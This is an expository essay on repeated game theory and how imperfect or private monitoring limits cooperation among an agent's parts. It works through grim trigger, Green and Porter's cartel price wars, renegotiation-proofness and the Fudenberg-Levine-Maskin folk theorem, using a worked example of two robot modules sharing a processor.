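# Imperfect and private monitoring as a limit on cooperation among an agent's components

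## What does it mean for the parts of an agent to monitor one another?

People often describe a single agent as if it were several. When a person plans to save and then spends, friends say that one side of her won. Neuroscientists describe brain systems that pull behaviour in different directions, and engineers build robots from software modules with separate tasks. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an account of how such parts could cooperate without a supervisor. The parts interact repeatedly, and each does its share because the others can respond later if it doesn't. Economists developed this account for firms and trading partners. It assumes that a failure leaves some trace the others can respond to. When the traces are noisy, or each party sees traces that the others don't, cooperation becomes harder to sustain and in some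 cases impossible.

A *composite agent* is any system that an observer describes as several parts, each with its own choices and possibly its own aims. One part *monitors* another when it receives a signal, such as a memory, a nerve impulse or a logged message, that depends on what the other part did. The parts need not be conscious. "Seeing" is shorthand for receiving a signal, and "punishing" for behaving differently afterwards.

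### Why describe one agent as several

Economic theory usually gives each agent one utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always picks the higher number. The standard defence is that an agent without such a function wastes resources or lets others exploit it. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on the foundations of agency, gives a counterexample. An agent might keep a pepperoni pizza if it has one, keep a mushroom pizza if it has one, and trade either for a pizza with both toppings. No single ranking of the toppings reproduces this behaviour, yet nobody can exploit the agent, because it never trades in a circle. A committee of two would behave identically if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each could veto any trade. The essay extends the point to all preferences without cycles, including those that depend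 on how the agent reached its present state. Human preferences seem to depend strongly on this history, so the essay proposes that people behave approximately like such committees.

This is a fairly good reason to allow the description, but it does not show that the committee members exist as separate mechanisms in anyone's head. It also leaves out uncertainty, which the essay itself calls an open problem and which matters a great deal for monitoring. The members of the pizza committee vote on proposals that all of them can see, and none of them can act without the others knowing.

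Philosophers and psychologists came to the idea of a divided agent differently, through failures of self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which a series of choices serves a person badly although each choice seems to serve her well. For example, smoking ten thousand cigarettes noticeably affects a person's health, although one more makes no noticeable difference. Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, treats the will as a bargaining situation, comparable to the "will" of a nation. He argues that people achieve consistency most effectively when they recognize that their similar choices over time are related like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but that this method has compulsive side effects. *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem* (1985) surveyed the study of economic relations within one person and described the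 field as still programmatic, with no accepted paradigm.

Jamison and Wegener make the boldest claim in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, that people treat their future selves as truly separate persons, and that this is true of brain systems and decision processes as well as of convenient models. They cite studies in which the brain systems for thinking about other minds resemble those for imagining one's own future. That seems thin evidence for separate persons, since a brain might use one faculty to imagine any absent point of view. Game theory requires only that choices made at different places or times favour different things.

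There are three common ways to divide an agent, and they differ in what the parts could know.

- **Successive selves** divide a person by time. Monday's self and Tuesday's self never meet. Tuesday's self learns about Monday through memory, records and consequences, while Monday's self can only predict Tuesday.
- **Simultaneous drives or brain systems** divide a person at a single moment. Some economic models, for instance, pair a farsighted planner with an impulsive doer. Both act through one body, and what each can register of the other depends on the connections between them.
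- **Engineered modules** divide a machine. A delivery robot might have a route planner that its designers score on speed and a battery manager that they score on remaining charge. The designers also choose which messages pass between the two, so that here monitoring is partly a matter of design.

### The running game

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses a partnership game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each either cooperate (make an effort) or defect (shirk). The first number in each cell is the payoff of the part that chooses the row.

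| | Other part cooperates | Other part defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two players are modules that share a robot's processor. A module cooperates by releasing computing time it does not urgently need, and defects by hoarding that time. Whatever the other module does, a module gets 1 more by hoarding than by cooperating. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. If they meet only once, both hoard and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

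They now play the same game in every period, forever. Economists call the single-period game the *stage game* and measure patience with a *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one period later and about 0.35 if it arrives ten periods later. A player's total payoff is (1 − δ) times the discounted sum of its payoffs in all periods. The factor (1 − δ) scales the sum so that a player who receives 2 in every period has a total payoff of 2.

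Suppose each module cooperates until any module defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this rule of permanent punishment *grim trigger*. In *Repeated Games*, Ozdaglar (2010) checks such a rule in two steps, which carry over directly to the running game.

1. If nobody has defected so far, continued cooperation is worth 2. A defection brings 3 now and 0 in every later period, for a total of 3(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.
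2. If somebody has defected, each module expects the other to defect from then on. Cooperating against a defector yields −1 and defecting yields 0, so each module does best to carry out the punishment.

The second step makes the threat credible, because neither module has to act against its own interest to punish. The threshold of 1/3 comes from comparing a gain of 1 today with a loss of 2 in every later period. The parts need more patience when they gain less from cooperating. In Ozdaglar's own example, the gain from defecting is also 1 but mutual cooperation yields only 1, so the threshold rises to 1/2.

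Whether the modules know which round is last also matters. If they do, both defect in that round because no later response can follow. Both can foresee this in the round before, so a threat of later defection adds nothing there either, and by the same reasoning cooperation unravels back to the first round. That is the strict prediction for fully informed players, but actual behaviour seems to be more cooperative. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) acknowledged that both anecdotes and experiments pointed to cooperation when the number of repetitions was large but finite.

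The running game is one case of a more general result, the *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists believed it before anyone had formally proved it. Kandori (2006) states it informally in *Repeated Games*, saying that an equilibrium can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome in a repeated interaction. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. "Mutually beneficial" means that each player gets more than it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. That secure level is 0 in the running game, because a module can always defect and its opponent can always defect in return. Sufficiently patient modules can therefore sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 0.

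Some of those pairs are far from fair. Suppose one module always releases its spare time while the other hoards in every third period. Over the long run, the first averages about 1 and the second about 2.33. The first module still does better than it would under permanent mutual defection, so the same threat sustains this arrangement if both modules are patient enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain cooperation. In other games, holding a defector down to its secure level may also hurt the punishers, who then need a reason to go through with it. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by having both switch to mutually damaging play for a fixed number of periods after any deviation, then return to cooperation. For more players, their solution rewards those who carried out a punishment, which requires the players' payoffs to vary sufficiently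 independently of one another.

A folk theorem identifies possible outcomes without predicting which one will occur. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the running game at every level of patience. Ozdaglar gives a three-action game in which players get 2 each if they play once, but the repeated version has an equilibrium in which they get only 1 each in every period, because anyone who deviates faces a worse punishment. Patience and good information make cooperation among an agent's parts possible, but something else, perhaps habit, training or a designer, has to steer the parts towards it.

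### What each part can observe

So far we have assumed that each module knows exactly what the other did. In the general model, each player receives a random signal at the end of every period, with probabilities that depend on the actions of all players. Game theorists divide these forms of monitoring into three classes.

Under *perfect monitoring*, every player sees every past action exactly. For example, two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school know for certain who turned up.

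Under *imperfect public monitoring*, all players see the same signal, which their actions influence but don't fully determine. Flatmates who share a heating bill all see the same figure, but a high bill may mean that somebody left a radiator on or that the month was cold. In Wolitzky's example, several firms choose how much to produce and then observe a common market price, which also varies with random changes in demand.

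Under *private monitoring*, each player receives a signal that the others do not see. For example, a customer who buys fruit from the same stall every week finds out at home how good it was, and the stallholder never learns what she found. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) lists goods of uncertain quality and secret price cuts among the applications. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) also gives the case of an employer who judges an employee's work by a subjective impression.

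Public and private signals can both be noisy, but players who see the same public signal can change course together. When the heating bill passes an agreed figure, all the flatmates know that it has, and they can tighten the rules together. The disappointed fruit buyer can't coordinate with the seller in this way, because the seller may have no idea that anything went wrong. Kandori traces the mathematical difficulty of private monitoring to this lack of common information. Public signals can also cause problems. In the running game, the parts can lose some of their payoff when the public signal is coarse, however patient they are.

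The payoffs in the table are averages. The theory assumes that what a player actually receives in a given period depends only on its own action and the signal, so it learns nothing more about the other player from its payoff. Without this assumption, a module that cooperated and received −1 could infer that the other had defected. The assumption has to be checked for the parts of a real agent, because a part that directly detects the harm from another's defection has evidence that the model leaves out.

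In real agents, the quality of monitoring varies widely. A bank statement gives a later self an almost perfect record of what earlier selves spent. A bathroom scale gives it a noisy record of what they ate over a week, because weight also changes with body water.

### Hidden actions, hidden characteristics and shared aims

Monitoring concerns what another part did, which is easy to confuse with what that part wants or knows. Mailath (2007) defines monitoring as imperfect when the past actions of all players are not public information, and information as complete when everyone knows the characteristics of all players and knows that everyone knows them. Perfect monitoring and complete information can each fail without the other. A flatmate may know that the others like warm rooms without knowing who touched the radiator, while a chess player sees every move but may not know what her opponent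 is planning.

Uncertainty about a module's actions and uncertainty about its characteristics call for different remedies. A complete log would settle every question about what the module did, but might not show what it would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Uncertainty about characteristics sometimes helps cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last period, in which a small chance that a player is "irrational" and will not simply defect can stop cooperation from unravelling, because an ordinary player then has reason to protect its reputation for being that irrational type. In the running game, by contrast, the parts know one another's payoffs from the start, and any difficulty comes only from uncertainty about actions.

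A *team problem* differs from both because all decision-makers share one objective and differ only in their information. The running game becomes a team problem if each module receives the sum of the two payoffs: 4 each if both cooperate, 2 each if only one does, and 0 each if neither does. Each module then prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Missing information can still lower both players' payoffs, as a coordination game in Wolitzky's lecture on further topics shows. Two players get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They agree about which result is best, but if only one of them has seen a reason to switch to B, both get nothing. Better communication would solve this problem, and adding a threat of punishment would not help further.

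The theory of repeated games therefore applies to the parts of an agent only under two conditions. Their aims must differ somewhere, though the conflict need not be deep. In the running game, both parts prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and disagree only about who should bear the burden of cooperating. If their aims coincide entirely, there is no temptation to deter. Partial coincidence also causes trouble. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that a part cannot be induced to punish another whose payoffs are identical to its own, since the punisher would suffer the same loss as the offender.

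The other condition is that the parts must be able to change their later behaviour in response to what they observed. Ozdaglar notes that if an opponent's future play does not depend on what a player does today, the player does best to maximise its payoff today. A module that runs the same routine whatever its inputs does not deter the other modules from defecting, even if it keeps a perfect log of their behaviour.

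Drives and modules fit the running game fairly directly, since the same parts meet repeatedly. Successive selves fit it less well, because Monday's self acts once and is gone. Tuesday's self cannot make it suffer for what it did, but can respond to a lapse by abandoning the diet or the savings plan. If Monday's self cares about the rest of the week, that prospect gives it a reason to keep to the plan, provided it expects Tuesday's self to know whether it did.

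## What does noisy evidence of defection cost, however patient the parts are?

When every part sees exactly what the others did, the threat of punishment does no harm, because patient parts never have to carry it out. But when the evidence is noisy, a bad outcome can occur even though every part cooperated. Punishing bad outcomes will then sometimes mean punishing parts that cooperated, but the parts can't ignore bad outcomes without giving up the threat that kept them cooperating. Economists worked out this problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high.

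### Price wars that nobody provoked

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that sell an identical product. As in the earlier example of imperfect public monitoring, all the firms see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price is at or above it, each firm produces its agreed share. When the price falls below it, every firm switches to the larger output it would choose if it never expected to meet the others again. This lowers everyone's profits, and after a fixed number of periods the firms return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The agreement holds if, at the agreed output, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected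 loss from the added risk of a price war.

No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats, and every firm can work that out, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. Green and Porter argue that if the firms ignored low prices they knew to be bad luck, overproduction would carry no risk, so each firm would start to overproduce. The firms comply only because they expect to suffer for low prices, so they have to be punished even when none of them has cheated. The punishment also has to fall on all of them together. The firms in the model can change only how much they produce, which moves the common price, so they could not punish a single suspect even if they had one.

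In Green and Porter's model, sudden falls and recoveries in price are part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had usually read them as the collapse and repair of a cartel, or as an attack on a new competitor. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions quite well. In their example, firms see prices weekly, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each such fall starts a ten-week price war. The industry therefore has about one price war a year and spends roughly a fifth of its time in one. These figures are close to Porter's separate estimates for the railways, which they treat as presumptive evidence for the model.

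### The cost in the running game

The two modules that share a robot's processor can face the same problem. Suppose they can detect only whether the robot finishes each delivery run on time. If both release their spare computing time, the run is on time with probability p. If exactly one hoards its spare time, the probability falls to q, whichever module it is. With p = 0.9, one run in ten is late even when neither module hoards, perhaps because a corridor was crowded.

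Let v be the highest payoff each module can get if both always share any punishment equally and neither randomizes its actions. A module's *continuation value* is the average discounted payoff it expects from the next period on. After an on-time run, this value is at most v. After a late run, it must be lower by some amount L, or hoarding would go unpunished. The payoff lost to noise can then be derived in three steps.

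1. Hoarding adds 1 to the current payoff, which has weight 1 − δ in the total. It also makes a late run more likely by p − q, for an expected loss of δ(p − q)L. The module cooperates only if this loss is at least 1 − δ, so the smallest sufficient L is (1 − δ)/(δ(p − q)).
2. Runs are late with probability 1 − p even if both modules cooperate. Their payoff is therefore v = 2(1 − δ) + δ(v − (1 − p)L), which gives v = 2 − δ(1 − p)L/(1 − δ).
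3. Putting the smallest L into this equation cancels every δ and leaves **v = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)**.

The loss from noisy evidence does not depend on how patient the modules are. Hoarding makes punishment only p − q more likely, so to offset a gain of 1, the punishment must impose a loss of 1/(p − q), measured in current payoffs. Cooperating modules suffer this punishment with probability 1 − p in each period. A milder change in the future is enough to deter more patient modules, but they also give that change more weight.

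The results vary enormously with q, even when p stays at 0.9.

| On time if one module hoards (q) | Late runs become likelier by a factor of | Best payoff for each module | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.75 | at least 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | at least 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0 | none is enough |

In the last row, the punishments use up everything that the modules could gain by cooperating, and they may as well hoard forever.

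Patience matters only for the last column. No punishment can push a module's continuation value below its secure level of 0, so L cannot exceed v. In the first row, (1 − δ)/(0.4δ) therefore cannot exceed 1.75, which requires a δ of at least about 0.59, and raising δ further gains the modules nothing. Under perfect monitoring, the threshold was 1/3.

Patience can even harm the modules if they punish too harshly. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the required L is only about 0.28, and a spell of mutual hoarding that lasts a little under two periods on average is enough. Under grim trigger, the modules would instead hoard forever after the first late run. Their payoff would be about 1.05 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.18 at δ = 0.99, because very patient modules care most about the long stretch after the first false alarm. Permanent punishment does no damage when monitoring is perfect, but here false alarms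 trigger it, and it destroys most of the gains from cooperation.

False alarms and missed defections also have very different effects in the formula. Suppose runs are never late unless a module hoards (p = 1), but nine in ten are on time even when one does (q = 0.9). The modules miss most defections and still get the full 2 each if δ is at least about 0.83. Now suppose hoarding always makes a run late (q = 0), but one run in ten is late anyway (p = 0.9). The modules catch every defection, but each module still loses about 0.11. If the parts are patient, a designer who wants them to cooperate through shared punishments should therefore worry first about false alarms.

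### Why the best play goes to extremes

The calculation above is a simple case of a general method. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed it in the 1980s while studying cartels like Green and Porter's, without assuming that firms use a trigger price and a price war of fixed length. They split the payoff of any equilibrium into what the players get today and the continuation value that follows each signal. Each continuation value must also be the payoff of some equilibrium, because otherwise the players would not follow the plan that produces it. Choosing a plan for infinitely many periods thus reduces to choosing actions for one period and a continuation value for each signal.

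The method can start from an overestimate of the payoffs the modules can support and lower it step by step. In the running game with p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, we can first let the modules promise each other any equal payoff between 0 and 2. These promises support a payoff of at most 1.975, so the modules could never honestly promise more. Capping promises at 1.975 lowers the best payoff to about 1.95, and capping them there lowers it again. The sequence converges to 1.75, the value from the formula. Wolitzky points out that this recursive structure depends on considering only equilibria in which players respond to the public signals alone. Once players act on private information about their own past, they no longer all expect the same future after a given signal.

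The main finding is that the best agreement uses only the best and worst equilibria. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), which reproduces part of a survey by Pearce, describes this for cartels. After a period of the best equilibrium, the firms either restart it or begin the worst one. They only ever produce two different quantities, and they never need a mild punishment for mildly suspicious prices. Milder punishments would have to cover more signals to deter equally well, and the added signals distinguish good from bad behaviour less sharply.

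Suppose that the modules in the running game can tell slightly late runs from very late ones. If both cooperate, 8 per cent of runs are slightly late and 2 per cent very late. If one hoards, the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. Punishing every late run gives 1.75, as before. Punishing only very late runs gives 2 − 0.02/0.18, or about 1.89, because hoarding makes a very late run ten times as likely but any late run only five times as likely. The modules punish less often but more severely, so they need more patience (a δ of about 0.75 instead of 0.59).

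Patience can nearly eliminate the loss if some outcome almost never occurs unless a module has hoarded, because very patient modules can punish only after that outcome. The loss remains, however patient the modules are, when even the strongest evidence of hoarding has a reasonably likely innocent explanation.

### A partnership that patience does not repair

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that in some games no strategy can avoid the loss, even one that treats the two players differently or counts failures over many periods. In its example, two partners each choose an effort, and their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success gives each partner a payoff of 1, and an effort of a lowers the payoff of the partner who makes it by c × a². Both partners see whether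 the project succeeded, but neither sees the other's effort.

When c = 2.8, partners who play once each choose an effort of about 0.18 and get about 0.27. If both chose an effort of about 0.36, each would get about 0.36, the best equal payoff available. Radner and colleagues prove that in the repeated game the average of the two partners' payoffs can never exceed 1 − c/4, here 0.30, for any discount factor below 1. The partners can capture only about a third of the possible improvement. When c is 3 or more, repetition brings no improvement.

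Sufficiently patient partners can reach the 0.30. Each makes an effort of 0.5 until the first failure, and from then on both make the low effort of the one-period game. Two efforts of 0.5 make success certain, so a failure proves that somebody shirked, and no false alarm ever occurs. The partners avoid punishments by working harder than is worthwhile, so their poor information leads to wasted effort instead of the price wars that Green and Porter's cartel suffers.

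The loss vanishes if the partners do not discount the future at all. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, shows that partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient effort. Intuitively, they can collect as much evidence as they need before responding, because no finite delay lowers that average. The best attainable payoff therefore stays at or below 0.30 as δ approaches 1 and jumps to the efficient level only when there is no discounting. Any real part presumably discounts the future at least slightly, so the case with discounting is the relevant one.

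Radner and colleagues explain the loss informally. If nobody can see a partner's effort, that partner must get less than the target payoff after a failure and more after a success, so that the average equals the target. When both partners' efforts are hidden, both need the bonus at the same time, so the target must be low enough for both to exceed it at once. In the running game, a target of 2 each is too high, because the modules cannot both get more than 2. If only one partner's effort is hidden, the bonus can come out of the other's payoff and the penalty can be added to it, and sufficiently patient partners can come close to efficiency. Two modules would therefore gain a good deal if a designer logged even one of them completely. When both are hidden, whether they can shift payoffs between them depends on whether the signals help to tell whose fault a failure was.

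### Would the parts simply agree to forgive?

When a punishment hurts both modules, both would do better to skip it once a run has been late. If they can communicate, they will presumably agree to skip it, and if they foresee this agreement, the threat of punishment deters neither of them. Green and Porter's firms want a rule, set in advance, of fighting when the price falls, because their agreement would otherwise unravel, but this does not explain why they would follow the rule once the price has fallen.

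Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, take up the objection for players who see each other's actions. They find it inconsistent to suppose that players who believe in cooperation would abandon it forever after one of them cheats once. They call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for every player than another of its continuations. Grim trigger fails this test in the running game because, after a defection, both players face a future worth 0 when they could return to one worth 2.

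But cooperation survives with a different punishment. Farrell and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running game. A player who defects must cooperate for some time while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. The injured player gets 3 instead of 2 during the punishment, so they have no reason to agree to skip it.

With δ = 0.9, one period of penance is enough. The offender's future is then worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7. Defecting yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, which is less than the 2 from continued cooperation. If the offender refuses the penance by defecting again, it gets 0 now and must start the penance in the next period, for a total of 1.53. That is less than 1.7, so it does better to accept. The arrangement works whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with this result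 and add that it is unusual, since in most games renegotiation does restrict what players can achieve. Even so, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test if the players are patient enough.

The theory itself has gaps. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistaken step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The penance arrangement doesn't depend on that proof, since it can be checked directly with the arithmetic above. The weak test also accepts permanent mutual defection, because that equilibrium contains no better continuation for the players to switch to. A stronger test compares an equilibrium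 with all others that pass the weak test, but in some games no equilibrium passes the stronger one. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that either test suits three or more players, because a subgroup might make its own bargain.

A more serious limit is that penance requires the modules to know who defected, and a late run does not show this. If the modules share every punishment equally, their continuation values rise and fall together, so both prefer whichever value is higher. The weak test therefore rules out any difference between the values after late and on-time runs. Without that difference nothing deters hoarding, so the equilibrium worth 1.75 fails the test. Permanent hoarding is the only equilibrium with shared punishments that passes.

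That verdict may be too harsh, because it assumes the modules can object to a punishment whether or not a better agreement could replace it. In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti allow an objection only if another self-enforcing agreement would never leave any player as badly off. In the running game with p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the modules' future is worth about 1.47 after a late run. Any agreement that supports cooperation, treats the modules alike and avoids random choices of action must at some point leave them at least that badly off. A module that objected to the short punishments would therefore have nothing better to propose, and the punishments would stand. The modules could still object to the threat to hoard forever, because milder punishments also support cooperation.

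The right test depends on how the parts bargain. According to an earlier version of the paper, it is unclear how to model renegotiation without a satisfying theory of bargaining power. Miller and Watson model negotiation and disagreement explicitly and find that the welfare players can attain depends critically on their relative bargaining power. The objection also assumes that the parts can make and accept proposals. Two modules whose response to late runs is fixed in their programs can't agree to forgive, so an engineer can make a shared punishment credible by giving them no means to call it off. The punishment still does harm, because the modules will carry it out after every false alarm that meets the rule.

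## When can a failure be traced to the part that caused it?

Shared punishments lower the modules' total payoff. If the evidence after a late run pointed to one module, the two could instead lower that module's future payoff and raise the other's by the same amount. This would still deter hoarding, but a false alarm would only move payoff from one module to the other. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for imperfect public monitoring. Roughly, patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation if different players' defections affect the public signals in statistically different ways.

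### A signal that names a suspect

Suppose that after each run, a diagnostic program sends both modules one of three messages. The messages are often wrong, with these probabilities:

| | No fault | Fault in module 1 | Fault in module 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Only module 1 defects** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Only module 2 defects** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the modules ignore which of them a fault message names, the message is equivalent to the late-run signal, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Each module then gets at most 1.75 under shared punishments.

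Suppose that a fault message moves an amount t of future payoff from the named module to the other. If both cooperate, each module loses t with probability 0.05 and receives t with probability 0.05, so the transfers cancel out on average. If module 1 hoards, it loses t with probability 0.4 and receives t with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.3t. Hoarding gains it 1, so a transfer of 1/0.3, or about 3.33 in current payoffs, removes the incentive to hoard. The same calculation holds for module 2.

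As in Green and Porter's price wars, penalties fall only on the innocent, but here the penalty is transferred to the other module. As with penance, that module has no reason to waive it.

An agent's modules can't trace a failure to the module that caused it if they observe only whether a run was late. Wolitzky considers a transfer from player 1 to player 2 after every bad signal. The transfer gives player 1 a reason to cooperate, but player 2 gains from bad signals and so has even more reason to defect.

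Treating the modules unequally in other ways does not help much either. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study a binary signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. With the payoffs of the running game, even very patient players cannot raise their total above 2 if they respond only to the public signal and do not randomize. Shared punishments already give them that total. Randomizing raises the best equal payoff only from 1 to about 1.04. It helps because a defection is much easier to detect when the other player also defects, but the players have to defect sometimes to get this benefit.

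### What the signals must distinguish

The theorem assumes two conditions, which can be stated with tables like the one above. With the other players' actions held fixed, the matrix P_i has one row for each action of player i, and each row lists the probability of every signal under that action. The actions satisfy *individual full rank* if the rank of P_i equals the number of its rows, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Each action then produces a distribution of signals that no random mixture of the player's other actions can reproduce.

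The binary signal passes this test in the running game, because the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are independent. It would fail if a module could also release half its spare time and the run was then on time with probability 0.7. The new row, (0.7, 0.3), would be the average of the other two, so the signal could not distinguish releasing half from a coin toss between releasing everything and releasing nothing. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a short note that draws on a survey by Pearce, states that large enough rewards and penalties can induce any behaviour if individual full rank holds, but that without it some behaviour may be impossible to induce, whatever rewards follow the signals.

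To tell two players apart, we stack their matrices P_i and P_j into one matrix, P_ij. The row in which both act as agreed appears twice, so the rank of P_ij can be at most its number of rows minus one. *Pairwise full rank* means that the rank reaches this maximum. For two modules with two actions each, the rank must be 3, so the three rows of the table must be linearly independent.

The three signal distributions are linearly independent, since their determinant is 0.12. Hoarding by module 1 changes the signal probabilities by (−0.4, +0.35, +0.05) and hoarding by module 2 changes them by (−0.4, +0.05, +0.35), and neither change is a multiple of the other. With the binary signal, both defections change the probabilities by (−0.4, +0.4), so the rank is only 2.

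*Pairwise identifiability* is a weaker condition, which requires that

**rank(P_ij) = rank(P_i) + rank(P_j) − 1.**

Pairwise identifiability allows one player's own actions to look alike. Suppose module 1 can hoard in two ways that leave the same trace. P_1 then has three rows but only rank 2, so individual full rank fails. The stacked matrix still has rank 3, as the condition requires. The modules can't tell which way module 1 hoarded, but they can tell its hoarding from module 2's, which is enough to direct the transfers.

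Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin link pairwise identifiability to transfers in *Erratum*. Suppose that some scheme of rewards and penalties would make each player willing to play its part in a given set of non-random actions. If pairwise identifiability also holds for every pair of players, then transfers that keep a weighted total of the players' payoffs constant can make them willing too. The note corrects a mistake that Songzi Du found in the original proof, and the result is unchanged.

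### The theorem and its limits

Levin (2006) states the theorem compactly in *Repeated Games II*. Each player's actions must satisfy individual full rank whatever the others do, and for every pair of players, pairwise full rank must hold at some combination of actions. The players' payoffs must also be able to vary independently. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any payoffs strictly inside the feasible set that give each player more than its secure level.

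A version of the result in which the only threat is a return to an equilibrium of the stage game requires a weaker condition. According to *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), a summary of the original article, one combination of actions with pairwise full rank is enough. The table meets this condition because its rows are independent when both modules cooperate. Mutual hoarding already holds each module to its secure level of 0, so in the running game this version covers every payoff pair that the stronger version covers.

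The summary also explains the inefficiencies in two earlier models. In the partnership of Radner and colleagues, the partners can choose among many levels of effort but see only success or failure. Green and Porter's cartel has a richer signal, the price, but its firms treat one another identically, so extra output from any firm moves the price in the same way. Slightly unequal treatment is enough to restore the folk theorem. In the extreme case where one firm already produces as much as it can and the other as little as it can, only the second can overproduce. Firms can also shift market share among themselves, so they need not all suffer together.

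The players may not want to play the combination of actions that distinguishes them. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* describes how they can stay close to the actions they want and occasionally mix in the ones that distinguish them. This is fragile because a player randomizes willingly only if its actions are equally good, and the future rewards that make them equally good usually depend on the exact discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore look for strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. Without a shared random device, such strategies almost never involve randomization, except when the players repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. A folk theorem still holds for these strategies if pairwise full rank holds at every combination of non-random actions and a technical condition is met. The parts of an agent are unlikely to know one another's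 discount factors precisely, so signals that distinguish the parts at every combination of non-random actions seem much more useful.

### Why patience matters again

With transfers, the modules can approach 2 each as δ rises to 1, but they can't reach 2 at any δ below 1. Levin's argument for why they can't applies whenever every signal can occur whatever the players do. To average 2 each, the modules would have to get 2 in every period, after every message. Their future payoffs would then be the same whatever the message, so nothing would deter hoarding.

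The obstacle is that the modules can't transfer payoff one for one from the efficient point. To raise module 2's payoff above 2, module 1 must release its time while module 2 hoards. In each such period, module 1 loses 3 and module 2 gains only 1.

If the modules aim slightly lower, say at 1.9 each, one-for-one transfers become possible. The largest such transfer from module 1 to module 2 is 0.2, which leaves them with 1.7 and 2.1. They can produce these payoffs by cooperating for nine-tenths of the (discounted) time and letting module 2 hoard alone for the rest. Deterrence requires a transfer of (1 − δ)/(0.3δ) in continuation value, which is at most 0.2 only if δ is at least about 0.94. With a target of 1.99, the largest transfer is a tenth as large, and δ must be at least about 0.994. Even these figures are too low in practice, because the modules must be able to make a second transfer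 in the same direction if the next message names the same module. Schemes that waste some payoff could work at a lower δ.

Wolitzky explains why enough patience always solves the problem when the conditions hold. His argument uses a set of payoffs that has a smoothly curved boundary and lies just inside the feasible set. Over short distances the boundary is almost straight, and moving along a straight boundary transfers payoff at a constant rate. If 1 − δ falls by a factor of ten, the transfers needed also shrink by a factor of ten, but the gap between the curve and the straight line shrinks by a factor of a hundred. The loss from curvature therefore becomes small relative to the current period's payoff, whose weight shrinks only tenfold.

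This convergence can be slow. *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) shows that, for payoffs above the players' secure levels, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ in the worst case. At that rate, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.975 halves the gap.

Direct payments would solve the problem. Wolitzky shows that players who can pay each other reach exactly 2 each at a δ below 1, if separate signals record their efforts. Payments also work with the three messages if a named module pays the other 3.33 immediately and both hoard forever if it doesn't pay. Paying is worthwhile if 3.33(1 − δ) is at most 2δ, which holds for any δ of at least 0.625. An engineer could give the modules tradable credits, provided that a credit is worth as much to one module as to the other. Two drives in a person probably have nothing they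 could trade on such terms.

### Holmström's team

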